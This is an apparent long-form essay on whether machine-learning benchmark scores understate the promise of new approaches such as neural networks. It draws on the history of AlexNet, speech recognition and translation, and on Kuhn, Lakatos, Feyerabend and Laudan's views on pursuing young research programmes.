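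In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that deep learning took over because of large datasets and better computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) similarly find essentially all the ingredients of modern machine learning in the decade after Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, an early neural network, in 1957. This is fair about the main ideas, but rectification and better training were minor ideas with large effects, as the Caltech-101 and MNIST results show. AlexNet changed the size, hardware and techniques together, so we can't tell from the contest result how much each contributed.

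A follow-up experiment helps separate the effect of the data. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its filters and retrained only the final step on Caltech-101. With 30 pictures per category, the network got 86.5% right and beat the best previous results. The same design trained from scratch on Caltech-101 alone got only 46.5%. Even with the techniques and processors of 2013, a large network did badly when trained on only those 3,000 pictures.

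### Speech and translation

In speech recognisers of the 1990s, one part compared short slices of sound with the sounds of a language, and others assembled the results into words. Most systems used a statistical method called a Gaussian mixture for the first part, though some researchers used a neural network. Researchers had adjusted the parts to suit one another over many years, so replacing one could easily make the whole system worse at first. A team that insisted on an immediate improvement might never find out whether the replacement was better.

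Deep networks overtook Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition around 2011. On recordings of telephone calls, a deep network got 18.5% of the words wrong, compared with 27.4% for a Gaussian mixture system. As with ImageNet, both systems were trained on the same labelled data, in this case 309 hours of speech, so the advantage came from the method and the computing power that made it practical.

The delay was longer in translation. Lotfi and colleagues trace neural attempts back to 1997, but statistical systems, which learned matching phrases from existing translations, performed better until the mid-2010s. In 2014, a neural system translating English to French scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. A standard phrase-based system trained on the same data scored 33.3, but the best system of any kind scored 37.0.

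Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks may have delayed neural translation but didn't prevent it, and eventually confirmed that it worked. A delay is plausible, because new methods had to compete with systems that had years of tuning and software behind them. But computers were also far slower in 1997, and large neural translators would have been impractical even with enthusiastic reviewers. The 17-year gap doesn't show how much of the delay came from the benchmarks.

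### Three ways to read the scores

The benchmarks may have understated the promise of neural networks. The best evidence for this is Caltech-101. A laboratory that used those scores to decide what to work on would have dropped convolutional networks in 2007, and again in 2010. The disappointing NORB trial would have led to the same decision about deep belief networks. MNIST is evidence against this reading. Convolutional networks were among the leaders there throughout, so a laboratory that relied on MNIST would have had little reason to drop them.

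The benchmark results can also be read as accurate measures of the methods of the time. Someone in 2008 with 3,000 labelled photographs and no other data was better off with a kernel method, and the 46.5% from 2013 shows that this could still be true after AlexNet. Likewise, the 2.95% from 1998 accurately measured how well people could then train a fully connected network on unaltered images. It was a poor estimate of how well people would eventually be able to train one, but nobody had designed the test for that purpose.

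The remaining reading, that a larger benchmark corrected a smaller one, is only partly right. ImageNet did reverse the ranking that researchers had seen on Caltech-101, and the retrained network then reversed it on Caltech-101 itself. But Caltech-101 had tested a different ability, learning from very few examples, so its earlier ranking was not a mistake. Systems built on hand-designed features also won the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011, and the larger benchmark could not show what a good network could do until someone had built one.

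The second reading fits the scores best, though part of the first could also be true. The scores mostly measured current performance accurately, and the mistake was to treat them as forecasts. They support the pruning argument's premise that an eventual winner can start out behind, at least on Caltech-101 and in translation. They also give some support to the premise that the size of the gap is a poor guide to later results. Between 2006 and 2010, networks ranged from nearly eight percentage points ahead on digits with noisy backgrounds to more than ten behind on Caltech-101.

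### How neural research survived

Few researchers worked on neural networks in the early 2000s compared with a decade later, but the work never stopped. One reason is that companies were using convolutional networks to read printed and handwritten text, and later for video surveillance. A method that reads the amounts on cheques well is useful to a bank even if it is poor at recognising animals.

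Public money in Canada also helped. Larochelle and colleagues thanked NSERC, the country's main funder of science and engineering research, the research network MITACS, and the Canada Research Chairs programme. Hinton listed the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research as one of his affiliations in *An efficient way to learn deep generative models*. The institute, which gave the CIFAR-10 dataset its name, had started a programme on neural computation under his direction in 2004.

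Affiliations and acknowledgements show who supported the work, but not why, or whether it would have ended without that support. The contrast with the United States is still suggestive. Koch and Peterson describe how, from the late 1980s, American government funders frustrated by earlier failures pushed AI towards measurable progress on specific tasks. If every funder had done this with the same few tasks, support for neural networks would have depended much more on which tasks the funders chose.

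Testing on MNIST took little compute, and these researchers' methods still did well on it. According to the University of Toronto notes, error rates on MNIST had long been too low to matter in practice, but work on it kept producing useful ideas. Hinton and his collaborators introduced dropout on MNIST in 2012, the same year that AlexNet, which was trained with dropout, won on ImageNet.

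## Why a benchmark can favour the established approach

A benchmark score can be accurate and still come from conditions that suit one approach better than another. Benchmark designers choose the problems, the amount of training data and the scoring rule, usually while the established approach is the best available. That approach has also had years of tuning, and often has chips and software designed for it. Some of these factors are much better documented than others, and several have at times helped a newcomer instead.

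### The choice of problems

SuperGLUE is a set of eight language tasks, and a model's overall score is its average across them. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked more than 55 models using each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one of these rankings, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top few models.

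The same thing happened outside language, when the researchers compared seven methods on 46 Atari video games. They measured how well rankings of the methods agreed using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on a single game had an average correlation of only 0.49 with the overall ranking.

These results are good evidence that a small lead can depend on which tasks the organisers happened to pick. They are weaker evidence of a bias towards the established approach, because a chance choice of tasks can also favour a new one. Most of the SuperGLUE models were also variants of one design, the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. About 50 of the SuperGLUE models didn't come first under any choice of four tasks.

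A benchmark can consistently favour the established approach only if its tasks share some feature that suits that approach. Dehghani and colleagues found such a feature in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Seven of its eight tasks involve relating two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A transformer can process both sentences together and compare each word in one with each word in the other. This advantage may have little to do with how well it represents language in general. Processing both texts together also often takes too much computation to be practical, since a search engine that worked this way would have to run the model on every pairing of a query with a document.

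Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged researchers to develop convolutional language models instead. They didn't test this, but they found that every widely cited paper they checked on improving pretrained language models used GLUE.

The ImageNot experiment is evidence against the idea that a benchmark favours the established approach, because the models kept the same ranking when the photographs were changed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes a similar result from researchers who rebuilt the ImageNet test set from scratch. The models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but stayed in the same order. Neither experiment shows how a very different kind of method would fare.

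### The amount of data

One method can be better with few training examples and another with many. If their errors are plotted against the number of examples, the two curves cross. Suppose that, with n training examples, the methods get these shares of test cases wrong:

incumbent error = 2n^(−0.2)

newcomer error = 6n^(−0.3)

The newcomer starts with a larger error, but its error falls faster as n grows.

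| Training examples | Incumbent error | Newcomer error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.502 | 0.755 |
| 10,000 | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| 59,049 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 100,000 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.126 | 0.095 |

The curves meet where the two errors are equal. Setting 2n^(−0.2) = 6n^(−0.3) gives n^0.1 = 3, so n = 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A benchmark with 10,000 examples would correctly show the incumbent six percentage points ahead, and one with a million would correctly show the newcomer three points ahead.

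A second newcomer might have an error of 2.389n^(−0.2). At 10,000 examples, its error is also 0.379, so a table of scores would show the two newcomers as equals. But its error falls no faster than the incumbent's, so it never catches up. With a million examples, its error would still be 0.151. The pruning argument's second premise describes this situation, in which the size of the gap doesn't show which newcomer will win.

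Testing at more than one dataset size would help. From 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the first newcomer halves its error, while the second cuts its error by only 37%. Machine-learning papers used to show such results as learning curves, but according to Koch and Peterson, tables that give only the final accuracy have largely replaced them.

Even with a learning curve, the crossing point is hard to predict, because a small error in measuring the slope would greatly change the forecast. If the first newcomer's exponent were −0.28 instead of −0.3, the curves would meet at about 920,000 examples rather than 59,049.

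Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, draw a similar pair of curves, which are illustrative and not based on measurements. They say deep learning typically needs large datasets to do well, and that other methods, such as support vector machines, can often do better on small ones.

Image recognition fits this pattern. Kernel methods beat neural networks on the small Caltech-101 dataset but lost to them on the much larger ImageNet. The two datasets also had different photographs and categories, so we can't attribute the whole reversal to the amount of data.

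In that case the small benchmark favoured the established approach. Deep learning is now the established approach, and large benchmarks are more likely to favour it. A new method that learns well from a few hundred examples could look poor on a benchmark that supplies millions.

The length of a text can matter in the same way. Koch and Peterson point out that the computation a transformer requires grows with the square of its input length, while that of the older recurrent networks grows in proportion to it. For a text ten times as long, a transformer requires a hundred times as much computation and a recurrent network ten times as much. A benchmark of short passages would hardly show this weakness.

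### Years of tuning

Researchers who work on an old benchmark can use what earlier researchers learned about it. On GLUE, for example, people found that models did well on two of the tasks only after training on the data for a third, and later papers did the same. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a new method may not be able to use such tricks, which puts it at a disadvantage. They also note that most papers building on the vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to images, start with the weights its developers released and keep the original settings. Researchers with a wholly different design have to find good settings themselves.

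Simple trial and error can also produce a gap. Every method has settings that the researcher must choose, such as how far to nudge the weights at each training step. Suppose that a method scores 80 on average across reasonable settings, and that the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The expected best score then depends on how many settings someone tries:

| Settings tried | Expected best score |
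|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 81.5 |
| 100 | 82.5 |

If researchers have tried 100 settings of the incumbent and only one of an equally good newcomer, the incumbent will appear to be 2.5 points better. A newcomer that averages 81, one point more than the incumbent, would reach a best score of about 82.5 after ten tries, which would only tie the incumbent's best.

Giving both methods the same number of tries would remove this part of the gap. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) mentions researchers' calls for scores that account for tuning and computing budgets, but adds that such scores can't make up for the far greater number of hours people have spent improving neural networks. Equal tuning compares the designs that exist today, and a new method's design may still be immature. Before 2012, for example, no amount of adjusting the training steps would have given convolutional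 networks the rectification that doubled their score on Caltech-101.

### Chips and software

Neural networks rely heavily on matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. Software packages such as PyTorch and TensorFlow also automatically work out how to adjust their weights. Dotan and Milli say that other types of model gain much less from these tools. As deep learning became popular, companies designed chips specifically for it, which made it easier still.

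The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this the "hardware lottery". In Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li's summary of her account, a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

The earlier example shows how large the effect could be. With a million examples each, the newcomer's error is 0.095 and the incumbent's is 0.126. Suppose that the available chips run the newcomer ten times more slowly, and that both methods get the same training time. While the incumbent trains on a million examples, the newcomer gets through only 100,000, and its error is 0.190. The newcomer would catch up only if training ran long enough for the incumbent to get through about 59 million examples, a thousand times the 59,049 needed at equal speed.

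These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the established approach's advantage is over most alternatives. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li use the example of Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty with probabilities. These models have never received as much money, software and attention as neural networks, so we don't know whether they would match them if they did.

Neural networks were once at this disadvantage. According to Koch and Peterson, training them on ordinary processors was slow, and custom chips were too expensive. In the late 2000s, Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors could make training much faster. Those chips had been made for games and film effects, so the hardware that helped neural networks displace their rivals came from outside the field.

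### A single score

Averaging several tasks into one score can hide a new method's strengths. Suppose the established method scores 85 on each of eight tasks, while a new one scores 95 on seven of them and 10 on the last. The new method averages 84.4, so it ranks below the established one despite beating it on seven tasks. Dehghani and colleagues argue that averages favour well-rounded models, even though many users need only one of the tasks. But someone who needs all eight would be right to prefer the established method.

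The metric can also change the apparent size of a lead, even when the ranking stays largely the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that under ImageNet's five-guess rule, guessing "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would count as correct for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, though the other four guesses are absurd. Other photographs show several things but have only one label, so a sensible answer can count as an error. When experts allowed several correct labels per photograph, the gaps between the models shrank but their ranking barely changed.

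Accuracy scores also leave out the resources a method uses, so a method that needs less energy or personal data gets no credit for it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Readers who see only the scores can't tell whether a cheaper method might have done as well with the same budget.

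### The pressure to beat the best score

In machine learning, a new method usually has to outperform the best existing one to be taken seriously. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the field's "iron rule". Koch and Peterson say that the leading conferences gradually came to require the best score on a benchmark instead of theoretical novelty, though that score alone was never enough for publication. They think the safest choice for a researcher's career is therefore to improve the current best method slightly.

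This makes the established approach's other advantages matter more. A new method could be three points behind because it has had less tuning, and another year's work might close the gap. But if reviewers reject the first paper, its author may struggle to get the money or time for that work.

*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) adds that the rule favours large laboratories. They can combine a new idea with a big model and many experiments, while a small group may be unable to test the same idea at the scale reviewers expect.

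Most of this evidence consists of interviews and argument rather than counts of rejected papers, so it is hard to say how strictly reviewers apply the rule. They have not always applied it to every dataset. The 2007 network was published even though it trailed kernel methods by ten points on Caltech-101, and it came close to the record on MNIST. Some organisers have also tried to relax the rule. In 2020, a major language-processing conference told its reviewers not to reject a paper just because it failed to beat the best score.

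### Does the comparison depend on what the judge already favours?

Dotan and Milli argue that the choice between two types of model partly depends on which one the judge already favours. To compare them, someone must decide which problems matter and how much data and computing power to allow, and people who are committed to one type already have views on these questions. For example, someone who works on deep learning will tend to think that tests with plenty of data are the important ones, while someone who works on a method that needs little data may disagree.

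Their main example is the rise of deep learning. A team led by Jürgen Schmidhuber had used neural networks to win four computer-vision contests between May 2011 and September 2012, but those wins affected the field much less than the ImageNet result did soon afterwards. Dotan and Milli think ImageNet's size was an important reason for the difference. PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest, had 19,737 images in 20 classes in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,461,406 in 1,000 classes. When ImageNet's creators presented it in 2009, some critics asked what use thousands of categories were when programs couldn't yet recognise one object well. After 2012, far more researchers accepted that large datasets were the way to make progress, so they adopted a new view of how to test models along with a new type of model.

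Dotan and Milli compare judging approaches by a benchmark to choosing between two early theories of light. Newton's theory dealt mainly with refraction, the bending of light as it enters glass or water, and Huygens's with interference, the way light waves combine. Anyone who used an experiment on refraction to settle the choice would be treating refraction as more important than interference.

Supporters of kernel methods and of neural networks could agree on what an error rate was and still disagree about which error rates to care about. So this argument holds even if we reject Kuhn's more disputed claim that people in different paradigms use words differently and even see different things.

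But this dependence has limits. People didn't have to favour neural networks to see that AlexNet had won, because the runner-up had the same photographs. People also often choose a test for practical reasons rather than out of loyalty to a method. A company with a million photographs to sort needs the method that works best at that scale, while a hospital with 3,000 scans needs one that works with few examples. Once they have specified their needs, they can compare methods by how well they meet them. The comparison is hardest when a field is choosing what to develop for purposes that nobody has specified yet.

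A benchmark can also favour a new approach. The ImageNet contest suited neural networks, even though hand-designed features were standard when it began and nobody entered a deep network in its first two years.

### How benchmarks opened the field and then narrowed it

Koch and Peterson describe an earlier case in which a benchmark helped a newcomer. In 1985, Allen Sears, a manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, proposed giving research grants to whoever scored best on data the contestants had not seen. In 1987, his colleague Charles Wayne organised the first such contest, in speech recognition.

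One of the two entries used hand-written rules, and the other used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates which words are most likely to have produced a sequence of sounds. The score was a crude count of correct words. Linguists who preferred theory had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", but it won by a small margin. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical method won decisively, which settled years of argument.

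Over the next two decades, researchers developed many kinds of model, including decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks. Koch and Peterson think this variety lasted partly because data and computing power were still too limited for any approach to greatly outperform the others. Reviewers also considered qualities other than accuracy, such as simplicity and mathematical guarantees.

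They searched about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches. Work on neural networks rose steeply from 2013, while work on the others stayed roughly flat. Because the field as a whole was growing fast, the other approaches' share of it shrank.

Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks, which rewarded small improvements to whichever approach already scored best, and partly to the shift of money and computing power to large technology companies. A senior scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the easiest option because it guaranteed some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their study, adds that deep networks are hard to understand, which made it harder to judge them by anything but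 their scores.

The publication counts can't show how much of the narrowing was a mistake. They would look much the same if researchers had dropped the other approaches simply because neural networks worked better, which they did for many tasks. The interviews suggest that incentives also played a part, but neither kind of evidence shows that any particular abandoned approach would have overtaken deep learning.

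### When the newcomer gets the better treatment

The pressure to beat the best score also creates a bias in favour of the new method. Researchers have good reason to tune their own method carefully and to spend less time on the baseline, the older method they compare it with. In the tuning example, if they try 100 settings of their own method and one of an equally good baseline, they will report a lead of 2.5 points. The lead would disappear if they tried the same number of settings for both.

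There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Dehghani and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis of information retrieval, the study of how to search documents. It found that researchers had often failed to compare their methods with the strongest available baselines, and attributed a decade of stagnation to this. Papers could keep reporting improvements while the field made no progress. Eriksson and colleagues mention a 2021 survey that also listed inadequate baselines among recurring problems in machine learning.

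Researchers can favour their own method by choosing a suitable test as well as a weak baseline. Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, has no standard test, so papers differ in their datasets, metrics and ways of splitting the data. In one case, changing the metric changed how the same methods ranked. On Atari games, some researchers tuned their method separately for each game while others used one set of settings for all of them. Researchers also sometimes leave out experiments that went badly. Dehghani and colleagues think that machine learning has largely overcome the problem of weak baselines, but clearly not that of inconsistent tests.

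The meaning of a gap depends on who ran the comparison. A loss is worse than it looks if the new method's own developers tuned it carefully and it still lost to a lightly tuned baseline, but less serious if they compared it with a leaderboard score that other people had spent five years improving. A single comparison can also be biased in both directions, as Larochelle and colleagues' 2007 comparison was.

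All this supports the second premise of the pruning argument, because a gap in benchmark scores reflects how people treated the methods as well as how good the methods are. But not every newcomer with a low score is better than it looks. A newcomer can also be tuned more than the established method, and correcting for that would lower its relative score.

This argument is stronger for some new approaches than for others. A slight variation on the established approach can run on the same chips and use most of the same techniques, so a large gap between their scores probably reflects a real difference. A radically different approach may lack suitable chips and techniques and may need a different amount of data, so its early scores are much weaker evidence of how good it could become.

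## Judging promise as distinct from present performance

If an early score is weak evidence of how good an approach could become, people need some other reason to adopt the approach. In chapter XII of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that early converts to a new paradigm must often act "in defiance of the evidence provided by problem-solving". They know that the old paradigm has failed on a few problems, and they need what Kuhn called faith that the new one will succeed on many.

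One of Kuhn's examples is Copernicus, whose system put the Sun at the centre. It predicted the positions of the planets hardly any better than Ptolemy's until Kepler improved it, and it did not lead directly to a better calendar. Some of the most convincing evidence that the Earth turns, Foucault's pendulum, came three centuries after Copernicus, far too late to help anyone choose between the two systems. Somebody had to develop the theory in the meantime, and Kuhn argues that a paradigm without early supporters is never developed enough to persuade hard-headed scientists.

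Kuhn thought a crisis in the old paradigm gave scientists a reason to look for a replacement, but not to pick any particular one. Some picked one because it seemed simpler or neater. Patton adds that, in Kuhn's account, younger scientists switch more readily because they have invested less in the old paradigm. None of this shows that the converts choose well, and Kuhn admitted that people who desert a tradition for aesthetic reasons often turn out to be misled. He explained why a field needs some people to take the risk of switching, but not how they could judge which risks are worth taking.

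### Sheltering a young programme

In *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, instead of a single theory. A research programme has a fixed core of assumptions and a plan for improving everything around that core.

His model case is Newton's work on the planets, which began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed Sun. Newton's own third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he let both move. He then added more planets, gave them size, made them spin and finally let them pull on one another. He must have known that the first versions were false, and he knew roughly what would replace them. Scoring the first version against observations would have revealed very little about the programme.

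Lakatos considered a research programme progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions hold up, and degenerating if its supporters only patch it after each failure. He argued that scientists shouldn't discard a young programme just because it hasn't overtaken a powerful rival, and should shelter it "for a while" if it would count as progress were the rival not there. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, needed this kind of patience. For decades it trailed a theory that described heat without mentioning molecules, and it moved ahead only in 1905, when it explained the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid.

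Lakatos didn't say how long to wait before judging a research programme. Paul Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, objected that without a time limit nobody knows when to apply Lakatos's standards. But any limit is arbitrary, because a programme that looks stuck may be about to recover, and someone who has waited ten years can always ask for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* notes that Lakatos made the difficulty worse by insisting that even a degenerating programme can recover.

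One of Lakatos's examples shows how long it can take to explain the evidence against a research programme. In 1815 William Prout, a physician, claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole numbers. His programme rested on the idea that all atoms are built from hydrogen atoms. Many measured weights didn't fit. His supporters blamed impure samples and worked on better purification methods, but some exceptions remained. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas gave up and declared the theory baseless. Another chemist, Marignac, replied that the methods might still be at fault. After 1910, Ernest Rutherford's school worked out that one element can have atoms of different weights that behave identically in every chemical reaction, which meant that chemists had been measuring averages.

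Lakatos concluded that there had never been a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. He conceded that he had tidied up the history, since the real Prout denied that there were any exceptions. The answer came from a distant line of research. Another fifty years of purifying chemicals would not have supplied it, because no chemical method could separate the atoms. Stas therefore had a good reason to stop purifying them, even though the idea behind the work was partly right.

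### Tenacity and proliferation

Feyerabend's own advice was more permissive. He recommended *tenacity*, which means keeping a theory even when plain facts contradict it, and *proliferation*, which means developing alternatives even when the established view seems flawless.

He argues for tenacity because a theory and the other sciences needed to test it rarely mature together. Nobody could expect a good account of how the eye works with a telescope to appear alongside Copernicus's astronomy. Some of the evidence against a new theory may therefore show only that the theory doesn't yet fit the rest of science. Similarly, a machine-learning method can perform poorly because it has no suitable chips or software.

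The argument for proliferation, or developing rival theories, is that people often need a rival to see what is wrong with the accepted theory. Feyerabend pointed out that physicists could not use Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, to refute the older theory of heat directly. They first needed the kinetic theory. A new approach therefore has some value even if it never replaces the old one. For example, a method that learns a task from a few hundred examples shows that the task doesn't require a million.

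Unlimited tenacity protects hopeless ideas as well as good ones. Researchers who had applied it to the vortex theory of the planets would still be working on that theory. Feyerabend wrote that there was no need to suppress "even the most outlandish product of the human brain", which is easy to accept if the alternative is censorship. But developing an idea, unlike leaving it alone, takes years of somebody's time.

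He made one exception, saying that scientists should drop a theory when a rival makes its difficulties more acute and also promises to solve them. This rule works well against an old theory in decline, but it could be too harsh on a newcomer, because an established method will often do well at exactly the things the newcomer does badly.

### Acceptance and pursuit

Laudan distinguished *accepting* an approach, which means treating it as the best available, from *pursuing* it, which means judging it worth developing further. These arguments tend to conflate the two. A hospital that has to sort scans next week should use whichever method now makes the fewest errors. A laboratory planning the next five years can look at the same error rates and work on a different method without contradicting the hospital's decision.

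This makes Kuhn's remark much less puzzling. An early convert only has to think that the new paradigm might become better and that finding out is worth the effort, not that it is already better. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris write in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (2025) that philosophers now widely recognise that pursuit requires less evidence than acceptance. Citing the philosopher Shaw, they add that there is little agreement on what exactly pursuit requires.

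Laudan held that it can be rational to pursue an approach because it is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if it has solved fewer so far. Suppose that in one year an incumbent cuts its error from 10% to 9%, while a newcomer cuts its error from 40% to 20%. If each keeps cutting its error by the same proportion every year, the newcomer will be ahead by the end of the third year, with an error of 5% against the incumbent's 7.3%.

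Rapid improvement doesn't reliably indicate promise, because it is easy to achieve from a low start. The newcomer's developers may have cut its error from 40% to 20% by borrowing techniques that everyone else already used, and once those run out the error may stick at 15%. Fully connected networks, for example, improved quickly on handwritten digits but were still well behind convolutional ones in 2005. Convolutional networks later also improved quickly on Caltech-101, and they went on to win.

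It would be fairer to compare the newcomer's rate of improvement with the incumbent's when it was at the same level of performance. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the newcomer has better computers and can copy the incumbent's tricks. It also matters whether the rate is per year or per researcher. If a thousand people improve the incumbent by five points a year and ten people improve the newcomer by two, the newcomer is slower per year but 40 times faster per person, though nobody should expect the next 990 people to be as productive as the first ten. Neither rate can be measured for an approach that no one has worked on yet.

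A research programme can also make progress on the wrong problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of this. Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. Each attempt raised smaller problems, some of which he solved, and these raised smaller ones still. He ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Anyone counting solved problems per year would have rated the programme highly. The same could happen to a new paradigm if its supporters keep designing tests for it and judging it by them.

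Other philosophers have proposed signs of promise that don't depend on a track record. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues review several of them:

- Ernan McMullin asked whether an idea seems able to handle the field's outstanding problems, open up new territory or unite areas that had been separate.
- Rune Nyrup counts it in an idea's favour if it would explain a lot, were it true.
- Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer look at how well an idea hangs together with what scientists already know.

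That last sign is risky for judging new paradigms, because a field's background knowledge comes largely from the established paradigm, and a radically new one will tend to fit it badly.

### Weighing the chance of success against the cost

Economic accounts treat the decision to pursue an idea as an investment. They go back to the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who complained that "proposals for hypotheses inundate us in an overwhelming flood" while testing each one takes considerable resources. This gives a practical reason not to stick with an idea indefinitely, since doing so leaves less time for others.

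Curtis-Trudel and colleagues build on a model of Nyrup's. Pursuing an idea can end with scientists accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Each outcome has a probability, a value for knowledge and a cost in time, money and other resources. The worth of pursuing the idea is then

worth of pursuit = expected value − expected cost

where the expected value is the value of each of the three outcomes multiplied by its probability and added up, and the expected cost comes from the three costs in the same way.

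In the simplest case only success has any value. Suppose that a successful newcomer is worth 200 units and that developing any newcomer far enough to find out costs 1. Then

- with a 2% chance of success, the worth is 0.02 × 200 − 1 = 3
- with a 0.2% chance, it is 0.002 × 200 − 1 = −0.6

The break-even chance is 1 in 200, so the first newcomer is a good investment and the second is a bad one, even though both will most likely fail and they may have identical scores today. If nothing else distinguishes a newcomer from the rest, whether it is a good investment depends on the *base rate*, the share of similar newcomers that succeed, because that is the best estimate of its chance.

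A clear failure has some value if it saves other people from trying the same thing, and this can change whether an idea is worth pursuing. In the 0.2% case, pursuit would break even if each failure were worth about 0.6 to the field. A cheaper test would also help: cutting the cost from 1 to 0.1 would raise the expected value from −0.6 to 0.3.

The same reasoning partly answers Feyerabend's objection about time limits. Suppose an approach has a 10% chance of being able to work at all. If it can, each year of development has a 25% chance of producing a breakthrough, which is worth 100 times the cost of a year's work. Every year without a breakthrough makes it less likely that the approach can work.

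| Failed years so far | Chance that the approach can work | Expected value of another year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.92 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 1.47 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 1.12 |
| 4 | 3.4% | 0.85 |

After the fourth failed year, another year is worth less than it costs, so the developers should stop. If a breakthrough were worth 200, they should stop after the sixth. These limits aren't arbitrary, but they are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and nobody had a sound basis for such guesses about Prout's idea in 1860. A discovery elsewhere or a much faster chip would also change the numbers and could make the approach worth another look.

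Curtis-Trudel and colleagues don't say how to set the model's values, because these depend on what the researchers want. Supporters and critics of a new approach will set them differently, so the model shows where they disagree but not who is right. They also designed the model for ideas smaller than a paradigm, such as single hypotheses and models. They argue that it is still relevant to paradigms, since anyone who pursues a paradigm has to pursue some of the ideas within it.

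Their main interest is in how deep learning changes the costs of research. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take weeks or months, while AlphaFold, a deep-learning system from Google DeepMind, can predict it in seconds. They imagine a scientist with 100 ideas that cost the same to pursue, and the first is the most valuable. If a new tool makes the other 99 much cheaper to pursue, the scientist may do better to drop the first and work on some of the others.

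That is sensible for the scientist, but it could count against a radical new paradigm. The established paradigm's tools mostly reduce the resources needed to pursue ideas that suit those tools. A new paradigm that can't use them needs as many resources as before, so it becomes a worse investment relative to everything else, even though it is just as promising.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call one version of this an "efficiency trap", in which choices that save effort now can create more work later. Some biologists want more work on how proteins fold, as well as on predicting their final shape. The worry is that neglecting the theory would weaken the field's ideas, which would then be hard to rebuild. A related risk is that researchers can put great effort into raising a benchmark score when it is unclear whether the benchmark measures the ability they care about.

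### Newcomers that have not won

Most discussions of promise rely on approaches that eventually succeeded. The criteria look less impressive when applied to some that haven't.

Deep belief networks started strongly enough to deserve support by both Laudan's and Lakatos's standards, but AlexNet later won the ImageNet competition without their training method. They helped revive interest in neural networks, and other neural networks then replaced kernel methods, so whether deep belief networks failed depends on how failure is defined.

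In 2017, Hinton and two colleagues presented a form of capsule network, which replaces single units with small groups of units so that each group can represent the position and tilt of part of an object as well as its presence. They had good reason to expect this to help, because convolutional networks tend to lose such information, and the first results on MNIST were excellent. On harder images, capsule networks trailed well-developed convolutional networks, and later attempts to scale them up had little success. After nine years, they have not replaced convolutional networks. A supporter could blame chips and software designed for other networks, but a critic could reply that nine years is long enough.

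Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, from 2024, are a more recent case. They have an adjustable curve on each connection, where an ordinary network has an adjustable number. The first results suggested that small Kolmogorov–Arnold networks could match or beat larger ordinary networks on some mathematical and scientific problems. Other researchers then compared the two kinds with the same number of adjustable values or the same amount of computation. Ordinary networks did better on most of the tasks, including image and language tasks, while Kolmogorov–Arnold networks kept an advantage at representing formulas. The early comparisons had made the new networks look better than they were in general. They may still prove to be a specialist tool, and two years is too soon to rule out wider use.

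Each of these approaches started with a plausible idea and some striking results, as did convolutional networks. Three cases are far too few to show how often such signs mislead, but they show that the signs are not enough on their own.

### Why a list of winners can't supply the base rate

Books and articles describe many ideas that people dismissed and that later triumphed, but these cases alone can't show how likely a newcomer is to succeed. Suppose a historian finds ten of them in machine learning. The base rate is 2% if they came from 500 newcomers and 0.2% if they came from 5,000. The earlier calculation favors pursuing the next newcomer only at the higher rate, but the historian's list would be the same in both cases. Relying on such a list is an example of survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted because the others have dropped out of sight.

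A list of successful approaches can't show which signs of promise to trust. Suppose 20 of 10,000 new approaches will succeed, and 16 of those 20 improved rapidly at first. Whether rapid early improvement is a useful sign depends on how many of the other 9,980 also improved rapidly.

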